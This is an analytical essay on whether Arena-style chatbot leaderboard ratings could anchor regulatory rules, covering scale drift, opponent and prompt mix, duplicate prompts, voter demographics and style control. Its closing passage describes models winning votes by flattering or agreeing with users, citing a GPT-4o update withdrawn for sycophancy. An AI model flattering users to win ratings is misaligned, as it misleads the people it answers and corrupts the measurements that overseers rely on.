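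Some apparent changes in what users ask for are really changes in how their requests are classified. The share of requests that LMArena classed as "instruction following" fell in its 2025 data largely because LMArena had replaced the AI model that sorts them. A regulator who wanted to correct ratings for a changing mix of requests would first have to classify all the requests in the same way.

### Why ratings from two fits cannot be subtracted

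The anchor does not affect the gap between two ratings from the same fit, but a gap between ratings from separate fits also reflects any changes in the anchor, the method and the voters.

Chiang and colleagues' original leaderboard of May 2023 ranked Vicuna-13B, a small open model, first at 1169. That December, GPT-4's June version had a rating of 1153. The 16-point difference does not show that Vicuna-13B was better, since the December table put even the larger Vicuna-33B 60 points below GPT-4. Grok 3 had a rating of 1404 on the public board in early 2025 but 1071 in the sample results that LMArena published with its ranking code. Unlike the public board, the sample code does not fix Mixtral's rating at 1114, so the two Grok 3 ratings are on different scales.

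A safer method is to first compare the ratings of models that appear in both fits. Between the October table and Arena's board of 22 November 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 stayed at 1507 and Claude Fable 5 at 1504. Claude Opus 4.6 went from 1504 to 1503 in its High setting and from 1498 to 1496 without it. The scale had hardly moved, so it is reasonable to compare the two boards. The check would fail if several of the shared models had changed in the same direction.

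Unchanged ratings are evidence of stability only if the leaderboard has added new votes. IT之家's tables for 5–11 October and 12–18 October have identical ratings, but the leading models' vote counts are also identical, so the second table almost certainly reports the same fit as the first.

### Have the leading models drawn closer together?

Google launched Gemini 3 Pro on 18 November 2025 and reported a rating of 1501 for it. The highest rating in October 2026 was 1525, which suggests the leaders gained only 24 points in eleven months. By contrast, Arena reports that the average rating of its top five rose from a little over 1,000 in May 2023 to nearly 1,500 less than three years later.

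Neither figure is a reliable measure of progress. The longer series starts before Mixtral existed, when the site still used Elo updates, so its first and last ratings are on different scales. The 24-point figure is also a difference between ratings from two separate fits. Gemini 3 Pro was not in the top ten in October 2026, when the tenth-place model was rated 1494. Either its rating had fallen to 1494 or below, or Arena had stopped listing it, as it does with some retired models.

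If Gemini 3 Pro was still on the leaderboard, Gemini 4 Argon led it by at least 31 points, so subtracting their launch ratings understated the progress. Gemini 3 Pro would also have met the score rule at launch and stopped meeting it within a year. Drift could explain the change, but a launch rating based on a few thousand votes could also easily be 7 points too high by chance.

Gaps within a single fit give a better test of whether the top has compressed:

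| Fit | First to fifth place | First to tenth place |
|---|---|---|
| March 2024 (eduagarcia) | 54 points | – |
| July 2025 (LMArena's sample) | 46 points | 63 points |
| October 2026 (IT之家) | 24 points | 31 points |

The leaders seem to have drawn closer together. In July 2025 the first-place model would have beaten the tenth-place model about 59 per cent of the time, compared with 54 per cent in October 2026. Duplication probably does not explain the change, because both tables have several entries for the same model. Part of the change could come from the method, because the July sample uses no style control.

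The gaps are much larger on the web development board. In October its leader, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 1813 and the tenth-placed model scored 1674, a difference of 139 points, which corresponds to a 69 per cent win rate for the leader. The small gaps on the text board may therefore mean that voters struggle to tell good everyday answers apart, while the models still differ considerably on harder work. Small gaps also make the score rule more sensitive to drift, because a shift of a few points now moves more models across the threshold.

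### How drift affects the three rules

All four causes affect the score rule. To keep the threshold's meaning constant, a regulator would have to recalculate it after every change of anchor or method, using models known to have stayed the same. The regulator would also have to name the official copy of the ratings, because copies can differ. In *Text style control is out of sync*, andreferretti pointed out that Gemini 3.5 Flash was in the top ten on Arena's website but missing from its downloadable history. A maintainer then added it by hand.

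The rank rule always applies to someone, regardless of the anchor, but the definition of rank can change. LMArena used to publish only a model's best possible rank, so several models could share a place. It now gives each model a unique rank beside the rank spread. With the same October scores, this change would have cut the number of models that count as leading under a top-three rule from nine to three.

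The reference rule does not depend on the anchor either, but it fails if the reference model changes. Suppose a new model is 10 points worse than the reference, and the reference then loses 15 points through poorer hosting. The new model then leads by 5 points and triggers the rule falsely. If the reference improves by 15 points instead, a new model 10 points better than the version experts assessed appears 5 points worse than the reference, and the rule misses it.

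The reference also has to remain available. Arena's policy requires developers to keep a launched model accessible for only 30 days, and Arena can retire a model when a newer one in the same series appears. If Claude Opus 4.6 were the reference, Anthropic would control the service its competitors were measured against, and could change their legal duties by altering or withdrawing it. A regulator would need a copy that Anthropic could not modify.

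## How opponents and prompts affect the rating

A model's rating also depends on which opponents it faces and what people ask them. Neither would matter much if a single number could fully describe how good a model is, as the Bradley–Terry model assumes. Under that assumption, if A's results against B imply a 50-point lead, and B's results against C imply a 30-point lead, then A's results against C should imply an 80-point lead. *Re-evaluating Evaluation* (Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues, 2018) proved that ratings can reproduce every win rate exactly only if the leads add up in this way for every three models.

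If rating gaps do add up, a model's opponents affect only the precision of its rating. The fit accounts for opponents' strength, so with enough votes the model gets the same rating whether they are weak or strong. Close matches provide more information about the gap between two models. A model that met only opponents 400 points weaker would need about three times as many votes as one that met only equals to reach the same margin of error.

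### The same preferences can give different ratings

Real votes can break this pattern. Suppose a new model wins 60 per cent of its battles against P and 45 per cent of its battles against Q. P and Q have the same rating, which thousands of other battles have already settled. The results against P put the new model 70 points above them, and the results against Q put it 35 points below. No single rating can match both. The fit chooses the rating at which the model's predicted number of wins equals its actual number, so the answer depends on how often it met each opponent:

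| Share of battles against P | Overall win rate | Rating relative to P and Q |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 58.5% | +60 |
| 50% | 52.5% | +17 |
| 10% | 46.5% | −24 |

Voters have the same preferences in every row, yet the highest and lowest ratings are 84 points apart. More votes would reduce the margin of error around each rating but not the gap between the ratings.

Under the score rule, a model could cross the threshold because Arena had changed its opponents. The reference rule has a similar weakness. Voters prefer the new model to P in all three cases, but in the last one the new model is rated below P, so with P as the reference model it doesn't cross the threshold. A regulator could avoid this by counting only direct battles between the two models. But for a margin of 10 points, that pair would need almost as many decisive battles as Gemini 4 Argon had votes against all its opponents in mid-October.

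### When preferences form a circle

Head-to-head leads are furthest from adding up when A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, as in rock-paper-scissors. Balduzzi and colleagues found a case among Go programs. One version of AlphaGo beat a second version in 70 per cent of games, the second won every game against another program, Zen, and Zen beat the first in 60 per cent. Elo ratings predicted the wrong winner in two of the three pairings.

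They then gave each program extra numbers to describe its strengths against particular opponents. This "multidimensional" Elo predicted all three winners correctly. It would be awkward to use in a threshold, though, because it no longer reduces a program's strength to one number.

Chatbots that are good at different things could beat one another in a circle. Suppose coding, writing and mathematics each account for a third of requests. Voters rank the models A, B, C on coding, B, C, A on writing, and C, A, B on mathematics. Then A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each in two-thirds of their battles. If every pair meets equally often, the Bradley–Terry fit gives all three the same rating and predicts a 50% win rate for every pair.

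There is less evidence that this happens among leading language models. Liu, Gemp and colleagues (2025), in *Re-evaluating Open-ended Evaluation of Large Language Models*, compared 17 models and broke down the top models' ratings by opponent. The top three, two GPT-4 models and Gemini 1.5 Pro, each gained most from comparisons with other models from the same company, while comparisons with Mistral and Llama models lowered all three ratings. The researchers speculate that developers choose which models to release partly by checking that they beat the company's earlier or smaller ones. An AI judge made these comparisons, so human voters might not show the same pattern.

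### How a copy can change the order

Copies of a model are harmless if all the leads add up, but they can distort the ratings when preferences form a circle. If an exact copy of C joins the three chatbots above, B has two opponents that it usually beats, while A has two that it usually loses to. If every pair again meets equally often, the fit puts B about 58 points above A, although voters prefer A to B in two battles out of three.

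Arena's leaderboard contains many closely related models. Seven of the ten leading entries in IT之家's table for 12–18 October came from Anthropic, and four of those were Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7 at two settings each. The Claude entries would distort another model's rating only if it did unusually well or badly against them, and the published table does not show results by opponent.

Listing copies of a model affects other models' ranks even if it doesn't change their ratings. A company that listed its best model at three settings could fill the top three places, and a rule that covered only the top three would then place no duties on its competitors.

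Balduzzi and colleagues designed *Nash averaging* so that adding copies of a model would not change the ratings. It treats the win rates as a game in which two players each choose a mixture of models and try to beat the other's mixture. At equilibrium, neither player can gain by changing their mixture. If several mixtures qualify, the method uses the one with the most even weights. Each model's rating is its average result against that mixture, measured in log-odds (the logarithm of wins divided by losses, which is proportional to rating points).

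If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, all by the same margin, the equilibrium mixture gives each model a third of the weight. When a copy of C is added, the two copies share C's third, so all the ratings stay equal.

When there is no circle of models in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, this method puts all the weight on the best model and rates every other model by its distance behind the leader. The leader's rating is therefore always zero, however capable it is, and when a better model appears, the ratings of all the existing models fall. This method has no equivalent of a fixed threshold such as 1500.

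The ratings can also change suddenly. In one of Balduzzi and colleagues' examples, three models share the weight until a gradual change in their results makes one of them dominant. Another model's rating then immediately drops by 1.5 log-odds units, about 260 points on Arena's scale. A regulator could hardly defend a threshold that a model might miss by 260 points because of a few extra votes.

### Should the winner of every direct contest come first?

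Voting theory offers a different standard, the Condorcet winner, which is a candidate that a majority prefers to each of the others. *Soft Condorcet Optimization for Ranking of General Agents* (Lanctot, Larson and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with five voters in which Elo does not rank that candidate first. Two voters rank the candidates A, B, C, and three rank them C, A, B. C beats both A and B by three votes to two, so it is the Condorcet winner. But all five voters prefer A to B, which gives A seven wins to C's six, so Elo puts A first.

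If C were the reference model, a rule based on these ratings would apply to A even though most voters prefer C to A. Whether that is a mistake depends on the rule's purpose. A wins more often across the whole field, which might be a better sign of general ability than their head-to-head result. But a rule meant to identify models that "beat" the reference should not include one that loses to it.

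Soft Condorcet Optimization is a method for finding the ranking that contradicts the fewest individual preferences. It replaces the yes-or-no count of contradictions with a smooth curve, so a computer can improve the ratings in small steps. The best solution always puts a Condorcet winner first if there is one, but the computer may not find that solution. In tests on thousands of sets of votes and rankings, the method put the Condorcet winner first in 92 to 100 per cent of cases with up to 500 candidates.

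Soft Condorcet Optimization's advantage over Elo depends on who plays whom. In simulated tournaments, the two were about equally accurate when pairings were random, but Soft Condorcet Optimization did better when players mostly faced others of similar skill. On 31,049 human games of Diplomacy, a seven-player board game, its ranking disagreed with a new game's result on an average of 8.1 of the 21 pairs of players, compared with 8.3 for Elo.

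The improvement is modest, and Lanctot and colleagues did not test the method on chatbot votes. The method's ratings also only rank the models, so a 20-point lead would not correspond to any particular win rate. The method could therefore support a rank rule or a simple reference rule, but not a score rule or a minimum margin.

### Which models Arena shows most often

Arena normally pairs models unevenly. For *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) collected about 5,800 battles between January and March 2025 and calculated each model's share of each day's battles. The highest one-day share was 34 per cent for models from Google and OpenAI, 22 per cent for xAI and 18 per cent for Meta, but only 3.3 per cent for Reka, a smaller company. The sample averages about 65 battles a day, so a one-day maximum probably overstates how often a model usually appeared. The differences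 are still large enough to suggest that Arena favoured some models.

Many of the researchers worked at Cohere, which has models on the leaderboard. They began the study after noticing that one of those models seemed to appear less often than its proprietary rivals. They also reported that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all Arena data. Access to this data matters for training, but the ratings depend more on which models are matched against each other.

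LMArena confirms in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that it shows the best models more often, whichever company made them, to give users a better experience. It disputes the claim that open models account for only 8.8 per cent of the data and puts the share at 40.9 per cent. Much of this disagreement is about which models count as open. Singh and colleagues attribute 8.9 per cent to fully open-source models and another 29.7 per cent to models whose developers publish the weights but not everything else, for a total of 38.6 per cent, which is close to LMArena's figure.

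The Decoder reported that LMArena was considering fairer procedures for choosing which models to show. *The Leaderboard Illusion* still states in its abstract for the 2025 NeurIPS machine-learning conference that proprietary models appear in more battles. Arena's April 2026 policy continues to allow extra battles for new and leading models.

The policy reserves only a fifth of battles for pairs of public models, so up to four-fifths could match a public model against an unreleased one. Singh and colleagues found that Arena removes battles with private models from the datasets it publishes, so outsiders could not use those datasets to check how those models affect public models' ratings.

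### What reweighting can correct

Arena reweights votes to correct for uneven pairing, and its policy claims that scores "remain unbiased" however often it shows each model. The usual technique weights each vote in inverse proportion to the chance of that pairing. If the new model in the first example has 900 battles against P and 100 against Q, each battle against Q counts nine times as much as one against P. Reweighting lowers the rating from +60 to +17, the same as with an even split.

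This correction makes the rating less precise, because it now depends heavily on the 100 battles against Q. The 1,000 votes give about as much precision as 360 evenly divided ones, so the margin of error grows by two-thirds. This partly offsets the precision gained from giving a new model extra battles, unless Arena spreads them across many opponents.

Reweighting also requires a target mix of opponents. The rating of +17 is correct only if P and Q should count equally. If a near-copy of P joins the pool and all three opponents count equally, the new model's overall win rate becomes 55 per cent and its rating rises to +35, even though the votes are as unbiased as before. A law that relied on the rating would have to specify the mix, for example by counting all versions of a model as one opponent.

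Weighting votes by opponent cannot make up for matchups that never took place. If a model left the site before a newer one arrived, the fit has to estimate the gap between their ratings from opponents they shared. The weighting also does not correct for an unusual mix of prompts.

### A change in requests can move a rating by 63 points

Suppose a model wins 70 per cent of coding battles and 40 per cent of all others, against opponents that all have the same rating. If coding accounts for 20 per cent of battles, the model wins 46 per cent overall and its rating is 28 points below theirs. If coding accounts for 50 per cent, it wins 55 per cent and its rating is 35 points above theirs. The ratings are equal when coding accounts for a third of battles.

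The mix of requests on Arena has changed over time. Singh and colleagues found that the share of requests in languages other than English rose from 23.9 per cent in April 2023 to 43.5 per cent in January 2025. Russian rose from 1 per cent to 15.7 per cent by December 2024. Chinese reached 16.4 per cent in March 2024, around the time that Arena introduced a Chinese leaderboard, but had fallen back to 6.2 per cent by January 2025. The rating of a model that is much better in Chinese than in Russian would have risen and then fallen without any change in the model's abilities.

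Current models seem to receive a similar mix of prompts. IT之家's October tables give both overall and coding vote counts for ten models, and coding's share of their votes ranges from 23 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5 to 29 per cent for Claude Opus 4.7. For the model in the example, a difference of 6 percentage points would change the rating by about 13 points. That could matter for a model close to 1500, but it is much less than the effect of raising coding's share from 20 to 50 per cent.

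Developers also have a reason to focus on the skills that the prompts test most often. Liu and colleagues simulated a leaderboard on which each new model had to have the highest Elo rating so far. The models kept improving at whichever skill was most common in the prompts and neglected the others. Adding the new prompts that best separated the existing models made this specialisation worse. The skills and models were artificial, but real leaderboards create the same incentive, because a small improvement in a common skill raises the average more than the same improvement in a rare one, even when the rare skill is the one a safety regulator cares about.

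### Retired models keep their old requests

When Arena stops showing a model, its past battles can stay in the fit, but they reflect what people asked at the time. Suppose the coding specialist in the example is the reference model, and Arena retires it while coding makes up 20 per cent of requests. Its rating stays 28 points below the rest of the field. If coding later rises to 50 per cent of requests, a new model level with the field still leads the reference by 28 points in the ratings. In a direct contest on current requests, the new model would be about 35 points behind, so it would falsely trigger the reference rule.

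Singh and colleagues found that Arena often retired models without announcing it. By spring 2025, 205 of 243 public models had almost stopped appearing in battles, but Arena's code listed only 47 as retired. The 205 included 88 per cent of models with published weights, 89 per cent of fully open-source models and 80 per cent of proprietary ones.

Researchers used a simulation to show how removing a model partway through could distort a ranking when the mix of tasks changes. Four models competed over 2,000 battles, with one type of task dominating the first half and another the second. Model B beat model D 90 per cent of the time on the first type but only 20 per cent on the second. When D stayed throughout, its later wins made up for its early losses. When D left halfway, its early losses still counted but it had no chance to make up for them, so D finished too low and B too high. The researchers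 invented these win rates and made them differ sharply between tasks, so the effect on Arena is probably smaller.

Retirement can also break the links between models. The Bradley–Terry fit has a unique solution only if, for every way of dividing the models into two groups, each group has at least one win against the other. In a second simulation, with seven models of known strength and few links between them, the fit ranked the four weakest in the wrong order. A complete break seems unlikely on Arena, where each new model meets several established ones. More likely, very old and very new models will be connected only through long chains of opponents, with each link adding some error.

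LMArena promised in its reply to mark retired models clearly, and the April 2026 policy commits Arena to a public list of them. Arena can also retire a model because several companies offer cheaper ones with better overall scores. It could therefore retire a model that is the best available at a particular task but mediocre overall, and the regulator would then have no current votes on that model.

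### One model, three places

Category tables make the effect of requests visible. Arena's coding board uses only the coding requests from its text battles, while its web development board is separate and has models build working web pages. IT之家's tables for 12–18 October give these places:

| Model | Overall | Coding | Web development |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 1st | 1st | 9th |
| Kimi K3 | 16th | 10th | 14th |
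| Qwen 3.8 Max | 22nd | 29th | 11th |
| MiMo-V2.6-Pro | 26th | 11th | 19th |

Some of these differences could be due to chance. MiMo-V2.6-Pro had only 1,107 coding votes, and its 18-point margin of error on that board covers many places. Gemini 4 Argon's fall to ninth is much too large to be chance. It was 18 points ahead of Claude Opus 5.5 overall but 135 points behind it for web development, where each rating had a margin of error of 15 points. Its predicted win rate against Opus 5.5 therefore falls from 53 per cent to 31 per cent. Opus 5.5 used a higher reasoning setting on the web development board, which may account for part of the change.

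OpenAI's models had a similar gap in August. Mehr News (2026), an Iranian news agency, listed GPT-5.6 Sol 18th overall but seventh for web development, where it ran with OpenAI's own coding software. A rating on the web development board can therefore reflect the tools around a model as well as the model.

Under a rule based on rank, the choice of leaderboard table would decide which companies had duties. In October, the top three for web development were Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Sonnet 5.5. Opus 5.5 was also in the top three overall, but the other two were outside the overall top ten.

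Between 21 August and mid-October, new competitors pushed Claude Opus 5 from first to seventh place for web development, although its rating was 1691 on both dates. Qwen 3.8 Max fell from third to eleventh even though its rating rose from 1669 to 1672. Kimi K3 fell from second to fourteenth, and its rating dropped from 1674 to 1654. A shift in the whole scale probably doesn't explain Kimi's drop, because the other two ratings barely moved. Kimi may have done worse against the new opponents or on newer requests, or its August rating may have been too high by chance.

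Even the coding table, which is more relevant to cyberattacks than the overall one, mixes different skills, such as designing an attractive web page and fixing a memory error. Narrower categories would separate these skills, but each category would have fewer votes and therefore wider margins of error.

### Estimating a rating for a single prompt

Prompt-to-Leaderboard, a method from researchers connected with Arena, estimates a separate set of ratings for each prompt. The researchers train a language model on past votes to take the text of a new prompt and produce a rating for every chatbot in the training data. The usual formula then turns these ratings into win probabilities for that prompt.

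The method doesn't need votes on every prompt because it learns from votes on similar prompts. If voters have consistently preferred model A's answers to database questions, the method predicts a high rating for model A on a new database question.

This could help a regulator keep the mix of requests constant. The regulator could choose a fixed list of prompts, estimate the win rates on each and average them. A sudden rise in Chinese or coding requests on the site would then not change the weights. For the coding specialist, the regulator would set coding's share once, and the rating would stay at −28 or +35 as long as voters' preferences didn't change.

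However, the method cannot rate a new chatbot until users have voted on it, and its predictions are least reliable for prompts unlike any that users have submitted. Averaging over more prompts does not help if all of them are unusual. The regulator would also depend on a second AI system, and would have to freeze that system or recheck it after each retraining.

### When people ask the same question again and again

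Popular test questions, such as how many times the letter *r* appears in "strawberry", have far more influence on the rating than other prompts because many users submit them. Singh and colleagues examined 197,217 single-turn conversations that Arena had sent to Cohere's models between November 2024 and April 2025. Removing duplicates discarded 20 per cent of the prompts on average, and 26.5 per cent in March. Of the prompts from December 2024, 7.3 per cent appeared again word for word in January. This repetition also makes the test easier to prepare for.

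A single question that many users ask can affect the ranking at the top of the leaderboard. Suppose a model wins only a fifth of its battles on a question that accounts for 10 per cent of votes, and half of its other battles. Its overall win rate falls to 47 per cent and its rating drops by 21 points, which is more than Gemini 4 Argon's lead over second place in October. Arena's stricter filter for repeated prompts should have reduced this effect since July 2025, but it may still miss rewordings of the same question.

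Liu and colleagues extended the idea behind Nash averaging to handle repeated prompts. In their three-player game, one player picks a prompt and scores when it clearly separates two models, the second picks a model to win, and the third picks a model to beat it. A copied prompt gives the first player no new option, so it should not affect the result. *Deviation Ratings* (2025) points out that earlier extensions of Nash averaging to more than two players could not guarantee this. Liu and colleagues restored the guarantee by choosing among equilibria with a measure that treats identical options as one.

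They tested the equilibrium method on 500 difficult prompts from Arena users, with Gemini 1.5 Pro as the judge. Gemini ranked first under this method, and most models had nearly the same rank as under Elo. They then added copies of prompts on which Gemini had done badly. Its Elo rank had dropped sharply after 250 copies, but it stayed first under the equilibrium method even after 500. Because Gemini was judging its own answers, its first place is weak evidence that it was the best model, but the contrast between the two methods does not depend on whether it was.

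The method would be hard to run on human votes because it needs a result for every pair of models on every prompt. The 427 models on Arena's November board form about 91,000 pairs. One vote for each pair on 500 prompts would take about 45 million votes, nearly five times as many as the text board had collected since 2023. Liu and colleagues say their method can handle tens of models. A regulator would therefore have to select a small group of models and probably rely on AI judges.

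Some repetition may be worth keeping. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) objects that a method which ignores copies of a task leaves no way to give important tasks more weight. On a site that helps people choose a chatbot, a question that thousands of people ask probably should count for more than one asked by a single person. A safety regulator would want different weights, since a request for help with malware may be rare on Arena and still matter more than many common questions. The regulator would have to set those weights itself, because neither how often people ask a question nor how well it separates the leading models would provide them.

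## Who votes and what they reward

All requests and votes on Arena come from visitors who chose to take part. A rating summarises those visitors' preferences, and a regulator can generalise it to other people only if they would have voted the same way.

### What is known about Arena's voters

Arena claims more than 10 million monthly users and over 700 million conversations. It has 82 million votes, so at least seven in eight of those conversations produced no vote. Arena does not appear to publish its voters' ages, countries or occupations, although it may have some of this information.

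*Danoliteracy of Generative Large Language Models* (2024) describes a smaller project, an online survey in which volunteers compared chatbot answers in Danish. The organisers promoted it mostly on channels for AI enthusiasts and professionals, and the volunteers who gave their details tended to be young men working in AI. In *Introducing SEAL Showdown*, Gu (2025) complains that popular leaderboards rely heavily on hobbyists. That may well be true of Arena, but Gu works for a competitor and gives no figures.

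More votes narrow the margins of error on Arena's leaderboard but do not make its voters representative, although Arena tells visitors that the leaderboard becomes more "reliable and representative" as they vote more. A representative sample requires a defined population and a known chance of selecting each member, whereas Arena's visitors decide for themselves whether to come, what to ask and whether to vote. A person who votes fifty times also has fifty times the influence of a person who votes once.

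Suppose voters under 35 prefer model A to model B in 60 per cent of battles, and older voters prefer A in 45 per cent. If the younger group casts 80 per cent of the votes, A wins 57 per cent overall and leads by 49 rating points. If the younger group casts only 30 per cent, A wins 49.5 per cent and trails by 3 points. With B as the reference model, the reference rule would apply to A in the first case but not in the second. If the leaderboard recorded voters' ages, its operators could reweight the votes to match a chosen population. Collecting more votes from the same mix of people would not correct for the age mix.

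### Leaderboards with different voters

Four other leaderboards recruit their voters differently. *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (Scale AI, 2025) describes the data-labelling company's own leaderboard, on which its contributors compare answers during their own chats. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026) presents HUMAINE, from Prolific, a company that recruits people for research. *compar:IA* (Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues, 2026) describes the French government's leaderboard of the same name as a public service for collecting French-language data. *SciArena* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduces a leaderboard, also called SciArena, on which researchers judge answers to questions about scientific literature.

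| Leaderboard | Voters | Data | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEAL Showdown | Verified contributors in over 100 countries | 108,176 battles by November 2025 | 26 in March 2026 |
| HUMAINE | 23,404 paid participants in the US and UK | 119,890 judgements on five questions | 28 |
| compar:IA | Anonymous, unpaid visitors, mostly French-speaking | 137,293 French votes with a winner | 116 |
| SciArena | Researchers, 102 of them in the first phase | 20,832 votes | 47 |

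HUMAINE comes closest to a sample of a defined population. Prolific recruited participants from 22 groups, defined by age, ethnicity and politics in each country, and weighted the results to match census data. Showdown has detailed data on its voters, who do not resemble the general public. Their median age is 31, and 89 per cent have a degree. They also have an incentive to take part. Bloomberg's *Scale Unveils New AI Model Leaderboard System to Rival LMArena* (2025) reports that they are unpaid but get free access to models that typically cost hundreds of dollars a month.

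Age had the largest effect on HUMAINE's rankings. A model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Mistral's Magistral Medium ranked first among Americans aged 18 to 34 but fifth among those aged 55 and over. In the UK, it ranked second and tenth in the same age groups. Some of this variation must be due to chance, because each group made only about 1,850 to 2,640 comparisons. But rankings varied less across ethnic and political groups of similar size, so chance probably does not explain the whole age effect.

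Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro did better among older participants on HUMAINE, and Gu reports a similar pattern on Showdown, where Gemini tied for first among users over 50 but not among younger ones. In *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market* (2026), people who mainly use Gemini are also older, with an average age of 42, compared with 38 for ChatGPT and 33 for Claude. Older people may like Gemini's answers more, or voters may prefer the style of the assistant they already use.

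Different groups also ask different questions. Participants on both leaderboards chose their own topics, so older people may have favored Gemini because they asked about subjects it handles well. A leaderboard would have to show every group the same answers to separate differences in taste from differences in topic.

Differences between two leaderboards are hard to attribute to their voters because the scoring methods may also differ. In September 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked first on HUMAINE, which has British and American participants, but fourth on Showdown, which has a global user base. Showdown's published ranking adjusts for style, and Gemini ranked first there too without that adjustment.

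The French leaderboard compar:IA agrees fairly well with Arena. Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, compared the order of 49 models that appear on both and found a rank correlation of 0.79, where 1 would mean an identical order. Language does not seem to explain most of the disagreement, because the correlation with Arena's ranking for French prompts was no higher, at 0.78 across 40 models. The remaining disagreement could come from the voters or from what they ask. Schools and universities use compar:IA heavily, and about 32 per cent of its prompts concern science, technology or education. Termignon and colleagues warn that self-selection and the mix of prompts affect the ranking.

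### Do experts vote differently?

Experts can notice mistakes that other voters miss, so a regulator might trust their votes more. Gu, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *How Profession Shapes LLM Usage*, took Showdown users' job titles from their CVs and tested whether a voter's profession helped predict the vote. It did, even after they accounted for the prompt's topic. The test shows that professions vote differently but not by how much, and with more than 100,000 battles it could detect quite small differences.

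In 32,535 coding battles, software engineers rated all four entries from the Claude 4.5 family higher than other voters did. This may be partly because engineers ask more often about infrastructure and security. Experts also tend to ask harder questions. Among prompts in their own field, 61 per cent from medical professionals and 51 per cent from legal professionals were highly difficult.

The researchers who vote on SciArena ranked models very differently from Showdown's users. SciArena's leading models included OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, as well as the Claude 4.1 series. When Scale AI added GPT-5 to Showdown, it ranked 19th at its default setting and o3 ranked 11th. Researchers may value careful reasoning more than casual users do. But SciArena also covers only scientific questions, gives the two models in each comparison the same excerpts from scientific papers and asks them to write in plain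 text, so the gap may also reflect these differences.

Expert votes are expensive, and AI judges are not yet an obvious replacement. The best judge Zhao and colleagues tested agreed with the researchers' choices 65.1 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Another option is to select harder questions, and Arena (2025) has called for testing models on expert-level problems drawn from real work. However, a person who can ask a difficult question cannot always tell whether the answer is right.

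### How style control works

Voters see how an answer looks before they read it. On Showdown, answers 2,000 tokens (word fragments) shorter than the competing answer won 20 per cent of the time, while answers 2,000 tokens longer won 67 per cent. These figures do not account for which models wrote the answers, so they partly reflect better models writing longer answers.

Style control tries to separate the two effects by adding measurements of style to the Bradley–Terry model:

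log(odds that A beats B) = β<sub>A</sub> − β<sub>B</sub> + γ<sub>1</sub>*d*<sub>1</sub> + γ<sub>2</sub>*d*<sub>2</sub> + …

β is a model's strength, and multiplying it by about 174 converts it to rating points. Each *d* is a difference between the two answers, such as how much longer A's answer is or how many more headings it has. Each γ measures how strongly that difference goes with winning. The computer estimates all these numbers together, and the adjusted ranking uses only the strengths. It can distinguish a model's strength from its style because the same model uses more formatting in some answers than in others.

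Suppose A and B are equally good, but A's answers contain more bold text, which raises A's odds of winning by 11 per cent. A then wins 52.6 per cent of its battles against B and leads by 18 points in the ordinary ratings. Style control attributes that lead to the bold text and gives the two models the same rating.

Zilinskas and colleagues estimated such effects from 127,092 French battles. The table shows how much a model's odds improve when its answer exceeds the other by one standard deviation, a typical amount of variation between the two answers:

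| Feature | Increase in odds of winning | Equivalent in rating points |
|---|---|---|
| Variety of vocabulary | 16.8% | 27 |
| Bold text | 11.0% | 18 |
| Length | 8.3% | 14 |
| Headings | 6.8% | 11 |
| Emoji | 3.3% | 6 |
| Code blocks | 2.4% | 4 |
| Lists | 1.7% | 3 |

All of these except lists were statistically significant. They are large compared with the gaps between Arena's leading models. But two leading models probably differ in style by less than one standard deviation on average, and French voters may not react to style exactly as Arena's do.

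The effect of any single feature is hard to isolate because long answers tend to have more of every feature. When Zilinskas and colleagues accounted for other formatting but not for length or language, the estimated effect of bold text was 19 per cent instead of 11. In the full analysis, bold text improved the odds by 15.8 per cent when users voted after one message but by only 3.1 per cent when they voted after several. People may rely less on appearance once they have read more, or those who continue a conversation may be more careful voters to begin with.

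On compar:IA's live leaderboard in July 2026, turning on the adjustment moved GPT-5.3 from 47th to first and Mistral Medium 2508 from second to 28th. A rule imposing duties on the developers of the top three models could therefore have applied to Mistral or to OpenAI, depending on a setting that any visitor can change.

### What style control leaves in

Arena's style control does not remove the effect of a confident tone, humour or flattery, and it does not account for variety of vocabulary, which had the largest effect in the French data. Zilinskas and colleagues caution that variety of vocabulary may partly reflect technical terms suited to the topic, in which case voters could be rewarding substance.

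Style control can also discount real improvements, since a longer answer may be more complete and headings can make a complicated explanation easier to follow. Showdown adjusts for loading time as well, because its users tended to prefer slower answers. Scale AI suggests that people associate a longer wait with more thorough thinking. If they are sometimes right, this adjustment penalises models for reasoning that improved their answers.

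Zilinskas and colleagues tested whether adjusting ratings for style makes them agree better with tests that have correct answers, as it should if style is mainly a distraction. They compared ratings of 38 models with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. The rank correlation was 0.72 for the ordinary ratings, 0.70 after adjusting for formatting, and 0.64 after also adjusting for length and language. Adjusting for formatting lowered the correlation on all seven benchmarks they examined, although chance could explain each drop.

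The index comparison did not include GPT-5.3 and Mistral Medium, so it could not test the largest changes. Still, there is no good evidence that style control makes a preference rating a better measure of ability. Zilinskas and colleagues recommend publishing both rankings, which is sensible for readers, but a regulator would still have to choose between them.

### Do voters choose correct answers?

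Voters often ask about things they do not know, so they may not notice a false claim. Petrova and colleagues cite Hosking and colleagues, who found that human feedback underweights factual errors and favours assertive answers. Petrova and colleagues also cite a study that found people give less weight to errors than advanced AI judges do, and more weight to whether an answer agrees with their own position.

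Voters' preference for agreement lets models win votes through flattery. Suppose users express an opinion in 10 per cent of prompts, and a model that always agrees with them wins 65 per cent of those battles and half of the rest. It wins 51.5 per cent overall, which corresponds to a rating lead of about 10 points. Style control would not detect this, because agreeing answers can have the same length and formatting as disagreeing ones. These numbers are invented, and the size of the effect on Arena is unknown. The problem also occurs outside leaderboards, as OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in 2025 for being too flattering.

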